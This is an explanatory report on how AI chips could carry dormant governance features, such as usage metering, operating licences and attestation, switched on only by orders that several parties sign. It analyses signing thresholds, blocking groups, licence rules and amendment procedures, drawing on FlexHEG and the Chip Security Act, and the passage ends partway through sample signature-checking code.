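# Multi-party cryptographic control over activating governance features in AI chips

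## Dormant chip features and who could switch them on

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, such as the H100. Developers train the largest AI models on thousands of these chips at once. TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States dominate the manufacture of advanced logic chips. Governments that want some oversight of advanced AI have taken an interest in the chips because they come from few factories and are easier to find and count than software or data.

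Some proposals would build the oversight into the chip. The manufacturer would sell the chip with a dormant feature, a built-in function that is switched off, such as one that counts computation. An activation order is a signed message that instructs chips to switch on a dormant feature with stated settings. Under multi-party cryptographic control, the order is valid only when several parties have signed it, such as the members of a treaty, a national regulator and the manufacturer. Each party whose signature counts is a signer. The signing rule, stored in the chip, sets which combinations of signers can validate each kind of order. A common form is "k of n", which requires signatures from a threshold number of signers, such as any three of five.

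The argument for selling chips with governance features switched off is that hardware changes slowly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to fully develop on-chip metering, and that deploying it widely enough would take another four years. States that agreed a treaty before asking for the hardware would therefore wait five and a half to eight years. If the feature is already in the chips, most of that delay is over before anyone signs a treaty. The drawback is that everyone who buys a chip in the meantime owns a machine with a function that someone else may later turn on, and buyers will want to know who can do that.

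### Metering, operating licences and attestation

Usage metering counts the work a chip does. A regulator might want it for rules such as the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ of these a second at the precision common in training, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, ten thousand H100s would pass the threshold in about 29 days. At present the regulator depends on the developer's own figure. With metering switched on, each chip could issue a signed count for the regulator to add up. The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against an owner who wants to cheat, because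 engineers designed them for debugging and firmware (the low-level software that runs a chip's internal controllers) can reach them.

An operating licence is a time-limited signed permission without which a chip slows down or stops. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, describe a scheme they call offline licensing, in which a GPU drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. If smugglers took such a chip to a country under export controls, the licensing authority could decline to renew the licence, and the chip would soon be close to useless for training. James Petrie, a researcher on hardware controls, has worked out a circuit-level version. He would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block would gate a piece of essential logic and hold a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts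 that logic and the chip fails. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take 400 million, only half of one percent of an H100's transistors.

Attestation is a chip's signed statement about its own state, such as which firmware it is running and with what settings. A hospital that rents an H100 from a cloud company can use this report to check, before sending any patient records, that the GPU is genuine and has its memory protection on. A regulator could use the same kind of report to confirm that the chip is running the metering firmware. Attestation is the most mature of these functions, since Nvidia sells it today for commercial security, but that product is far from fit for treaty verification. According to Ansari, the H100's version suits bounded tasks on a single GPU, while frontier training runs span hundreds or thousands of them, and a hostile state with physical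 possession of the chip is much harder to defend against than a curious cloud operator.

Intel already sells certain server processors with some functions turned off, which buyers can pay to enable later through a programme called Intel On Demand. The RAND researchers pointed to it as a commercial analogue of offline licensing. But Intel's customers ask for the activation and pay for it, whereas the owner of an AI chip may well prefer that a governance feature stay off for good.

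### Keys, signatures and the root of trust

All of these functions, and any order to switch them on, depend on digital signatures. A signer generates two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The private key produces signatures and the public key checks them. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

The message itself first goes through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fixed-length string, 256 bits in the commonest case. The same input always gives the same hash, a change of one character gives an unrelated one, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. Writing *m* for the message, *H* for the hash function, *sk* for the private key and *pk* for the public key, the signature is

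σ = Sign(*sk*, *H*(*m*)),

and anyone can compute Verify(*pk*, *H*(*m*), σ), which returns "valid" or "invalid". Suppose a regulator signs an order for monthly usage reports and somebody on the way changes "monthly" to "daily". The hash changes, the old signature no longer fits, and the check fails. Signers therefore approve an exact text with exact settings. A valid signature is evidence only that someone used the private key on that text. It carries no information about who was in the room, or whether the signer acted freely.

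The device that checks a signature needs only the public key, which doesn't have to be secret but must be protected from replacement. Designers therefore fix it physically, either in read-only memory set when the chip is manufactured or by burning microscopic fuses. The checking circuit is also small, at about 9,000 logic gates in Petrie's design.

Chips already use this machinery every time they start, in a process called secure boot. The chip first runs a small program in permanent memory, which loads the first piece of firmware, computes its hash and checks the manufacturer's signature on it against the fixed public key. The firmware runs only if the signature is valid, and it may then check the next piece in the same way. Engineers call the permanent program and the fixed key the root of trust, because every later check relies on them and nothing checks them. According to the RAND work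 that Ansari relies on, the H100's root of trust consists of keys that Nvidia fuses into the GPU at manufacture, and it supports both secure boot and attestation.

Each chip contains a private key that signs its own attestation reports. The manufacturer keeps a separate private key on its premises to sign firmware for whole product lines. An outsider who extracted a chip's key could forge reports from that one chip, but an outsider with the firmware key could change what every chip of that kind does.

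### What a single firmware key can do

To make H100s report how much arithmetic they do, Nvidia engineers would write firmware that reads the existing counters and sends out the totals. An employee with access to the signing system would sign it, and the company would ship it in a routine update. Each chip would verify the signature at its next start and run the code. No other party would have to agree. An insider who misused the signing system, a thief who copied the key, or a government with legal power over the company could use the same route, and the chip could not detect the difference because the signature would be the same.

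Firmware updates have two practical limits. New firmware cannot add circuits that the chip lacks, so a tamper-resistant meter has to be in the hardware already, as a dormant feature would be. An owner can also decline to install an update, especially in a data centre with no outside connection. But governance designs tend to remove this second limit deliberately. In the best-developed proposal, chips would have to install a firmware update at regular intervals, perhaps every three months, or stop working. These updates would deliver security fixes to every chip, along with anything else the holder of the signing key chose to include.

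A manufacturer can also impose monitoring without changing the firmware. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. This is a condition of doing business with Nvidia, which a customer could in principle break more easily than it could bypass a feature in silicon. Still, one company made this decision under heavy pressure from one government, and it applies to customers in many countries that had no say in it.

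Under a multi-party signing rule, the chip would require valid signatures from a minimum number of signers on a fixed list, rather than one from the manufacturer. A government that could command the manufacturer would then obtain one signature and still have to persuade enough of the other signers. This works only if the manufacturer's ordinary firmware key cannot be used to rewrite the rule.

### From approving training runs to approving features

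The idea of requiring several signatures entered AI governance as a way to control training runs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry and colleagues, described a mechanism that would let a run execute only after all the required parties had signed it cryptographically. Ansari compares this to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. Sastry and colleagues were guarded about hardware controls in general, and called remote enforcement through chips "highly speculative" and "unproven". In a 2025 paper, Haydn Belfield also proposed that large runs should need cryptographic approval from all parties before they began. The paper proposed four institutions for governing advanced AI, including a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

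Neither proposal deals with switching on a feature. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a set of reports commissioned by the British research funder ARIA, added that step. The proposal, FlexHEG for short, starts from the problem that rival states will not accept limits on AI without assurance that the others comply, but will not open their data centres to each other for checks. A neutral inspector could solve this, but the major powers are unlikely to find one they all trust, so FlexHEG would use a device instead.

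Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a general-purpose processor called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could measure the chip's work, encrypt and sign its output, and block anything that breaks the rules. Guarantee processors could also combine their records across many machines, so that a state could prove that a model's training used less than a set amount of computation without revealing the exact amount. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secret keys and could also blow fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues would keep this circuit self-contained so that nobody could trigger it remotely. They want the whole design to be open source so that states can audit it, and the supply chain to be monitored to the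 satisfaction of everyone who relies on it.

Two parts of the proposal involve approval by several parties. First, the guarantee processor can enforce a ruleset on the AI chip, and the power to set or change that ruleset could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. Second, Petrie and colleagues suggest, as a stronger measure in case others fail, that chips could require several states' approval for particular acts such as a large new training run. The first is a close precursor of an activation order, since turning on metering or licensing changes the rules a chip enforces. The second is similar to Sastry and Belfield's proposal. The same reports also suggest operating licences that need the approval of all or most of a defined set of governments. These fall between the two, because a licence authorises a period of operation rather than a particular run.

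A data centre might need approval for training runs many times a year, and no run can start until the signatures arrive. An activation order, by contrast, might come once in a chip's life. If the signers cannot agree on it, the feature stays off and the chip keeps working as sold. This suits chip owners but may be dangerous if the feature was meant for an emergency.

Ansari sorts the 20 mechanisms into four grades, from "currently deployable" down to "speculative". Multi-party cryptographic control of training runs is in the lowest grade, which is for conceptual proposals with no clear path to implementation. On-chip metering and hardware-enforced licences are one grade higher, among the mechanisms that need research and development. Ansari wrote of multi-party control in the April 2026 paper that "No prototype exists", and no public prototype seems to have appeared between then and early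 December 2026.

The rating comes from a literature review that took the more conservative view wherever sources disagreed, and Ansari did not attempt to build anything. Ansari's entry also groups the FlexHEG licence idea with the training-run schemes and does not grade the activation of features separately. It lists four open questions: how to manage the keys, what happens when a signatory does not respond, who chooses the signatories, and how much delay the approvals would add to starting a run. Delay hardly matters for an order issued once in several years, but the other three questions apply fully to activation orders. They are mostly about institutions and procedures, and none requires a new cryptographic invention. However, a signing rule is only as secure as the hardware that enforces it, and the evidence about that hardware is less encouraging. Petrie and colleagues are confident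 that some variant of FlexHEG is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and think a high standard of physical protection could take several years.

### The H20 dispute and the Chip Security Act

Ansari judges the main objection to remote control of chips to be political, because many states will not accept the leverage that one party would gain from holding the power to disable chips. A dispute in 2025 supported this view, even though nobody had publicly shown that the chip involved could be disabled remotely. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and asserted that American AI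 experts had described tracking and remote shutdown of Nvidia's chips as mature technology. It published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post the following week that building in kill switches would give hackers and hostile states a weakness to exploit.

Nvidia may well have been right that the H20 had no hidden functions, but a buyer has no good way to confirm this in a closed chip, and the manufacturer answers to a government with an obvious interest in having one. Multi-party control would help with part of this problem. If the signing rule gave Chinese signers enough weight to block an activation order, Beijing would have a technical reason, not just a promise, to believe that Washington could not switch on a declared feature alone. A signing rule offers no protection against undeclared features,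 which is why the open design and monitored supply chain in the FlexHEG proposal matter as much as its cryptography.

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chips. It could involve software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, and periodic on-site audits would qualify. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that inspections on a predictable schedule give smugglers time to move things, and that the deadlines are too long.

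The most demanding option under the bill is a location "ping". A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip returns a signed answer, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so an answer that returns within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, whose analysis Ansari summarises, estimated that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than a million dollars over several years. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, has since said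 in an interview in *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives told him privately the company could track its chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

The Act disclaims kill switches, which gives a foreign buyer some assurance, but less than it may appear. The disclaimer only limits what officials can read into one statute, and a later Congress can repeal it, whereas a signing rule in the chip would hold until the listed signers agreed to change it. The bill also leaves the decision with one government. The Secretary of Commerce must consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, but none of them has a veto, and foreign governments have no formal role. When senators moved in July 2026 to put this bill and two other chip measures into the annual defence bill, Beijing denounced the curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow,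 2026).

By early December 2026 the Act was close to becoming law. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the defence bill along with two other measures. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, so Scott's was the last approval the three measures needed, Faisal (2026) reported the next day in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final package, so the wording could still change, but enactment looks likely because Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for more than half a century. Commerce would then choose among inspections, company declarations and pings. If it chose pings, Nvidia could presumably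 deliver them in an update signed with its own key, and the governments of the countries where the chips are located could not block the update by withholding a signature.

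## Deciding which actions need signatures and whose

A rule that required multiple signatures only for activation would be easy to get around. Suppose that switching on usage metering required five of seven signatures, but the manufacturer could still issue bug fixes alone. The manufacturer could then include the activation in a bug fix. Designers therefore have to list everything a signed message can do to the chip and choose a signing rule for each action.

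### What the signatures are for

At least six actions involving a dormant feature should require signatures. They differ in what happens if the signatures never arrive and in the harm a small group could do by ordering the action alone.

| Action | If the signatures never arrive | Danger if too few signers can order it |
|---|---|---|
| Activate a feature | It stays off | One government or company monitors or restricts everyone's chips |
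| Change a setting within its range | The old setting stays | Reporting becomes more intrusive, up to the limit |
| Renew an operating licence | The chip slows down or stops | Smuggled chips keep running |
| Patch a bug | The weakness remains | A "patch" does any of the other things |
| Switch a feature off | It stays on | A few dissenters undo what the rest agreed |
| Change the signers or thresholds | The old rule stays | A faction removes its opponents |

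In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the engineering volume of the FlexHEG reports, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose requiring more approval for some kinds of update than for others. In their example, an update to the whole system might need a supermajority of signers, while a change to a parameter file might need only a smaller majority, as long as the new values stay within a specified range.

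Some software update systems and treaties already set different approval rules for different actions. The Update Framework, a specification for protecting software updates, divides signing among several roles, each of which can have its own keys and threshold. It allows a single key only for roles that carry minimal trust. The Chemical Weapons Convention has separate procedures for amending the treaty and for making administrative or technical changes to its annexes. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands used the annex procedure in October 2018 to propose a change to the treaty's list of chemicals, according to the Government of Canada (2021).

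A low signature threshold is tolerable for changing settings because the permitted range limits the damage. For example, metering might be allowed only if chips report at most once a week. The chip can check a proposed interval against that limit, so a small majority could at worst order weekly reports. The limit has to be absolute, because if each order could shorten the interval by up to 20%, sixteen orders in a row would turn monthly reports into daily ones. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, applies the same idea to licences. Each licence has a computing budget, and the hardware enforces a ceiling on that budget, whoever signs the licence.

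Speed is another reason to let a few signers adjust settings. In his talk *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025), David Dalrymple, who originated the FlexHEG idea, wants chips to accept new policies perhaps every ten minutes so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. Five or seven states are unlikely to negotiate anything that quickly, so they would have to agree the range of allowed settings in advance and authorise a small group to act within it.

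Patches are much harder to confine than settings, which are just numbers. A patch is a program, and the chip has no general way to distinguish a bug fix from a program that turns on metering or replaces the list of signers. The safe course is to require as many signatures for a patch to the guarantee processor as for an activation. The manufacturer could still sign patches to other parts of the chip alone, but only if the hardware prevents those parts from affecting the governance functions.

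A high signature threshold for patches is also risky, because it makes it easier for a state to block the fix for a bug it is exploiting. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a state that secretly finds a way to free its own chips from the rules. If this state could also block changes by withholding its signature, it might remain the only state not bound by the rules. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of this could make a shared ruleset unacceptable to many important states. Unanimity is therefore a poor rule for patches, because the state with the best reason to keep a bug open could do so alone. If five of seven signatures were enough, it would need two other signatories to refuse as well.

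The signatures an order needs should also depend on its scope. Petrie and colleagues distinguish rulesets, which would generally be the same for everyone, from discretionary mechanisms, which can target one device or owner. A state that signs a general order must accept its effects on its own chips. It gives up much less by signing an order against somebody else's chips, which is a reason to require more signatures for targeted orders. An owner who wants a feature on its own chips hardly needs anyone else's permission. In what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment, the owner accepts a ruleset for a fixed period, cannot remove it during that time, and can prove this to others.

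### Unanimity or k of n

Aarne and Petrie compare two main rules for changing what chips enforce. They prefer to start by requiring unanimity among a small set of approvers, probably major states or groups of states, whose public keys go into the guarantee processor during device assembly. The alternative is a k-of-n rule, which requires signatures from only k of the n approvers. Under that rule, states could have different numbers of votes, and a large multinational company might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote.

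Requiring every approver to sign would make abuse difficult, because a new restriction could pass only if all of them believed the risk was serious, and no group could use the mechanism for its own political ends. Smaller states would have little reason to join a scheme run by a few powerful ones, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc of smaller states could act as a single approver. For example, twenty small states could give a joint signature whenever eleven of them agree.

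Unanimity also lets the most risk-tolerant approver set the policy. For example, five states might agree on the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe but have different limits on how much risk they will accept before activating a licensing feature: 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%. Under k of n, the order goes through when the estimated chance reaches the *k*th lowest limit. The feature would be activated at 5% if three of the five states had to approve, at 10% if four did, and at 40% if all five did. Adding a sixth state can raise the highest limit but never lower it. It also slows negotiation, which Aarne and Petrie consider a problem because AI develops so quickly.

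The main reply is that caution about imposing rules is worth some delay. Another reply depends on what happens by default. If chips need fresh approval to keep running, unanimity gives control to the most cautious state, since any approver can stop everyone by declining to sign. Aarne and Petrie discuss this as something governments might want, on the grounds that AI development could affect all of humanity and should have the consent of all major stakeholders. They think the veto would be easier to accept if it applied to chips used for research and development but not to those running existing services. Choosing unanimity therefore doesn't settle who has control unless the designer also decides what happens when an approver doesn't sign.

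If an action needs signatures from only k of n states, one stubborn or reckless state cannot block the others, but the others can gang up on it. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a ruleset that throttles a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one country. The others might do this because of a political quarrel, or to force a leading AI developer to share its technology. Because the rule would formally apply to everyone, signing only general orders would give little protection.

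Aarne and Petrie offer several replies, none of which fully disposes of the objection:

- A supermajority's power over a single state may be desirable if that state is becoming dangerously dominant. Governments might accept this if they are unsure which of them it will be. But the United States and China can make a good guess, so the argument should appeal mostly to middle powers.
- A baseline ruleset, the minimum computation a chip always permits, would give an outvoted state something to fall back on. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely, and they expect a baseline to be very hard to build into early devices.
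- The chip could refuse any future rule that singles out a state. Nobody knows how to define "singles out" precisely enough for a machine to check.

They conclude that each major state would insist on enough votes to block new rules by itself, which brings the scheme back close to unanimity. That seems right for a system that can impose any rule, but less clearly so for a dormant feature with fixed limits. If an activation order can at most require weekly usage reports, an outvoted state has much less to fear, so k-of-n approval may be acceptable for metering even where it is unacceptable for licensing.

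Diplomats also use a rule between the two. An amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention needs a majority of all member states in favour and none against, and then ratification by all those that voted for it. A state that doesn't much care can abstain without blocking the amendment, whereas in a plain signature scheme abstaining has the same effect as refusing. A chip cannot easily apply the treaty's rule, because it receives only the messages that somebody delivers to it. Its owner would pass on a signed objection to an activation order they disliked, but withhold an objection to one they liked, such as an order that loosened a limit.

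### How many signers can block an order

A blocking group is a set of signers whose refusal makes the signing rule impossible to satisfy. If *b* signers refuse under k of n, *n* − *b* remain. The order is certain to fail when *n* − *b* is less than *k*, so the smallest blocking group has

*b* = *n* − *k* + 1

members. Under five of seven, three signers can block. Aarne and Petrie print the number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few: two refusals leave five signers, who can still pass the order. Under unanimity their formula would give a blocking group of zero.

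The same calculation works for votes of unequal weight. With 30 votes in total and a threshold of 24, a state needs seven votes to block an order alone. If three major states had seven votes each, each would have a veto, and the other states would share the remaining nine votes. An order would then pass with the votes of all three major states and any three of the other nine. Giving five states a veto while leaving ten votes for the others would require a threshold of at least 27.

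The size of a blocking group could also serve as the threshold for switching a feature off. Suppose five of seven signers activate metering over the opposition of the other two. If switching it off took only two signatures, the two opponents could immediately reverse the decision. If it took three, at least one of the five would have to change sides first. In general, when activation takes *k* of *n* signatures, the remaining signers cannot reverse it alone if the off-threshold *j* satisfies *k* + *j* > *n*. The lowest such *j* is *n* − *k* + 1, the size of the blocking group. If switching off also took five signatures, three signers could keep metering on against the wishes of the other four. That might be justified for a feature meant to catch cheating, since a cheating signer and two allies could otherwise switch it off.

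### Operating licences

Operating licences work the opposite way, because signatures keep the chip running and refusals stop it. Petrie and colleagues regard a withheld licence as the only reliable remote off-switch. The owner controls what information reaches the device and could block a "stop" message.

If renewing a chip's licence takes *m* of *n* possible signatures, *n* − *m* + 1 refusals disable the chip. With five states, disabling a chip takes five refusals if any one state can renew the licence, three if three must sign, and one if all five must sign. Aarne and Petrie propose letting any one of a set of major states license a chip, because disabling anyone's devices would then take a consensus. This answers the political objection that nobody should be able to turn off another country's computers. As of April 2026, however, Ansari had found no detailed design for disablement by consensus.

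A rule that lets any one state issue a licence also protects states that cheat. Aarne and Petrie describe a "missing chips problem", in which a government reports that some of its chips are lost but has moved them to a secret data centre. Denying licences to those chips would restore confidence, but under this rule the government could license them itself.

Updates raise a similar difficulty. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each licence could specify a minimum firmware version, so owners would have to install updates to keep their chips running. If any one state can sign licences, a state that dislikes an update can sign ones that specify the old version. A scheme that relied on licences to make chips accept an activation order would therefore need a stricter rule for renewing licences.

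At the other extreme, all the states must sign, so each has a veto over the others' computing. Aarne and Petrie discuss this as a way to preserve the balance of power. They don't expect states to use the veto regularly, but it would let those that are falling behind press the leaders to slow down or share technology. They compare it to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which rival states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects, and call their version less explosive. But it would let one hostile government stop much of the world's AI hardware.

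Signing keys could also be stolen. *Resourced Authority* calls the licence-signing key "the locus of governance authority", and a thief who obtained it would have that authority too. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which presents the circuit-level design by James Petrie, notes that stolen keys would allow unlimited valid licences. It recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the keys, and giving different batches of chips different keys so that one theft affects fewer chips. If any one of five states can issue licences, a thief needs to steal only one of the five states' keys. Requiring signatures from two of the five seems a reasonable compromise. A single stolen key could not produce a valid licence, a government could not license its own missing chips without an accomplice, and four states would have to refuse before anyone's chips stopped.

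### Combining different kinds of signer

A rule that only counts signatures treats all signers as interchangeable, which they often aren't. A treaty might instead require signatures from the manufacturer, the regulator and any three of five treaty members. This rule also takes five signatures from seven possible signers, but only 10 combinations of five satisfy it, compared with 21 if any five would do. Either the manufacturer or the regulator can block an action alone, but treaty members can block it only if at least three of them refuse to sign.

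Weighted votes can require approval from the manufacturer, the regulator and at least three of the five treaty members. The manufacturer and the regulator get three votes each, each treaty member gets one, and approval takes nine of the eleven votes. If either the manufacturer or the regulator refuses, the rest have at most eight votes.

Some useful rules cannot be expressed as weights and a threshold. Suppose there are two rival blocs, A and B, with three states each, and a rule requires two signatures from each bloc. The groups {A1, A2, B1, B2} and {A1, A3, B1, B3} satisfy the rule, but {A1, A2, A3, B1} and {A1, B1, B2, B3} do not. Each pair of groups contains the same states the same number of times, so the two pairs have the same total weight under any set of weights. But the two passing groups must together have at least twice the threshold, and the two failing groups must together have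 less. No weights can meet both requirements, so a chip that supports this rule must store a logical condition, not just a number.

Letting a second group of signers authorize the same action weakens vetoes. Suppose the chip accepts signatures either from the manufacturer, the regulator and three of the five treaty members, or from all five treaty members alone. The manufacturer can then block an action only if at least one treaty member also refuses to sign. This may suit a treaty whose members want the manufacturer's technical judgement without letting a company block actions alone.

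Deciding what each signer should contribute is separate from deciding how to count signatures. The manufacturer knows the hardware and can warn that certain settings would crash chips in working data centres. This is a good reason to require its signature on technical changes, but a weaker reason to require it on the political decision to activate. A regulator contributes legal authority and, in many countries, a decision that the chip's owner can challenge in court. Treaty members contribute the consent of states whose data centres the order will affect, which protects owners from a single government. An independent auditor could confirm that an order does what its sponsors claim, but should probably have no say in whether it is wise.

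*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) considers regulators, independent auditors and an international body as possible holders of votes and vetoes over training runs. It says these parties should have an incentive to judge risks accurately, and warns that the scheme could give enormous power to every party with a veto. It also points out that signers need enough information to decide, which for a training run may include a company's secrets. Informing signers is easier for an activation order, because the order concerns a feature that the manufacturer can document publicly. However, the evidence that the feature has become necessary may still be secret, and a state that got it from its intelligence services may find it hard to convince the other signers.

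### When several signers count as one

Petrie and Aarne's sample code for k-of-n approval ignores unknown signers and counts each known signer once, however many signatures it sends. It can't detect when two signers take orders from the same government. Because the chip only counts keys, the designers of the signing rule have to make sure that each key represents an independent decision.

In the compound rule above, the manufacturer could be Nvidia, the regulator the US Department of Commerce, and one of the five treaty members the United States. If the US government can compel Nvidia's signature, as the company's Fleet Intelligence decision suggests it might, the government controls three of the seven signers and needs only two other treaty members. The rule then requires three independent decisions instead of the five it appears to require.

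To find such problems, designers can group the signers by who can compel them and count each group. Under a *k*-of-*n* rule, a government that controls *k* signers can act alone, and one that controls *n* − *k* + 1 can block alone. With the same seven signers and a plain five-of-seven rule, the US government would control three, just enough to block, and the other members might not notice that they had agreed to an American veto.

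Splitting a state's vote among several people does not stop the state from controlling it. Aarne and Petrie consider giving each state several independent representatives who could vote differently, but expect that states would have an incentive to make them vote as a bloc. *Governable AI* (2025), a proposal for enforcing rules on AI systems, would let any M of N authorised individuals approve new rules, each signing with a private key stored on a USB device. If they all work for one ministry, this protects against a thief or a corrupt official, but not against a minister who orders them to sign.

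A signer's independence is a matter of degree. It depends on facts such as which government can give the signer a lawful order, where its staff and signing equipment are, and who appoints and pays its leaders. An international agency may be neutral by charter but still exposed to pressure from its host country. A formally sovereign state may sign whatever the ally that supplies its chips wants. No formula will settle such cases, but when in doubt it is safer to assume that a signer is dependent, at least when counting how many parties must agree before an order can pass.

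Rivals make good co-signers because they are unlikely to collude. Aarne and Petrie apply this idea to hardware. If two hostile blocs each supply a component that checks the other's, a country outside both can trust the device as long as it trusts the blocs not to collude. Similarly, requiring both an American and a Chinese signature would protect India from either power acting alone, though not from a deal between the two.

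### Changing the signing rule

Treaty membership changes, governments fall and companies merge, so a signature scheme needs a way to change its signers during the hardware's lifetime. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) propose letting each update change both the list of parties and the number of votes needed to approve the next update. They leave the implications of changing who may vote as an open research question.

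The threshold for amendments limits every other threshold. Suppose that activation takes all seven signatures but any four signers can amend the rule. Those four can lower the activation threshold to four and then sign the activation themselves. To prevent this under compound rules, any group able to amend the rule must also be able to satisfy the rule for every other action.

*Key rotation (and explicit self-revocation)*, a proposal to extend The Update Framework, would let a group replace its keys and its threshold through a message signed by a threshold of the old keys. In its example, Alice, Bob and Charlie share control of a project and any two can sign, so two of them could sign a new list of keys that leaves out the third. This may be convenient for colleagues on a software project, who can carry on when somebody leaves, but in a treaty it would let a majority expel a member that had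 relied on its vote for protection.

If every signer must approve changes to the signer list, none can be expelled against its will, but any one of them can block all changes, and a signer that has collapsed or lost its key would do so unintentionally. One compromise is to let a supermajority add signers but require the affected signer's consent for removal. Adding signers can still dilute a veto. If a five-of-seven rule becomes five of nine, blocking an order takes five signers instead of three, so a group of three states loses its veto.

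Dalrymple wants amendable rules so that a scheme could start as "unilateral or minilateral", under one government or a few, and become more multilateral later without new hardware. This requires what he calls "a quorum to change the quorum", meaning that the existing signers approve their successors. For example, the chips might at first accept orders signed by the United States alone. The United States could later sign an amendment that replaced its single key with a three-of-five rule shared with four allies, and those allies could then help approve a six-of-nine rule that included China.

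Starting with one government as the only signatory would let manufacturers sell the hardware years before a treaty exists, but the first foreign buyers would have only that government's promise to share control. Once it has signed the amendment that shares control, it cannot take the power back alone, provided that the chip will not reload the old rule. Until then it can activate any feature it likes, and it has an obvious reason to delay signing. After the H20 dispute, Beijing seems unlikely to accept such a promise, so starting with one party may work among allies but fail with China, whose participation matters most. Starting with a small group that includes a rival would take longer to negotiate but would be more credible.

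Dalrymple's partial answer is to let updates permanently rule out some future policies. A founding government could, for example, give up the power to disable chips before it sold any abroad. Petrie and colleagues think such restrictions are probably infeasible on early devices, at least in their general form. Engineers would need a formal language for rules, an exact definition in that language of something like "kill switch", and permanent firmware that nobody could correct. A dormant feature may need less. Fixing a minimum number of signers or a maximum reporting frequency only requires the chip to compare two numbers, although the circuit or code that compares them would still have to be permanent. Petrie and colleagues add that, even if the restrictions were feasible, there would be little guarantee that those in control would choose to limit their own power. Foreign buyers have some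 influence, since they can refuse to buy the chips until the founding government limits its power.

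## Choosing how the signatures are made and checked

Suppose that activating a feature requires approval from any five of seven signers. Designers can use either a multisignature scheme or a threshold signature scheme. In a multisignature scheme, each signer has its own private key. An order arrives with at least five separate signatures, and the chip checks each one against that signer's public key. In a threshold signature scheme, each signer has a share of a single private key, which nobody ever holds in full. Any five signers can use their shares to produce one ordinary-looking signature, which the chip checks against one public key. The chip can therefore count the signers of a multisignature but not those of a threshold signature, and most of the practical differences between the schemes follow from this.

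### Checking separate signatures

Petrie and Aarne give sample code for a k-of-n check in the FlexHEG guarantee processor. The code takes four inputs: the update file, a list of signatures labelled with the signers' names, a table of authorised signers and their public keys, and the number *k*. It then runs as follows:

1. Compute the hash of the file with SHA-256, a standard hash function.
2. Create an empty set for the names of signers whose signatures turn out to be valid.
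3. Take the next signature from the list. If the name on it is not in the table, skip it.
4. If the name is already in the set, skip it.
5. Look up the signer's public key and check the signature against the hash. If it is valid, add the name to the set.
6. If the set now contains *k* names, accept the update. Otherwise go back to step 3.
7. If the list runs out first, reject the update.

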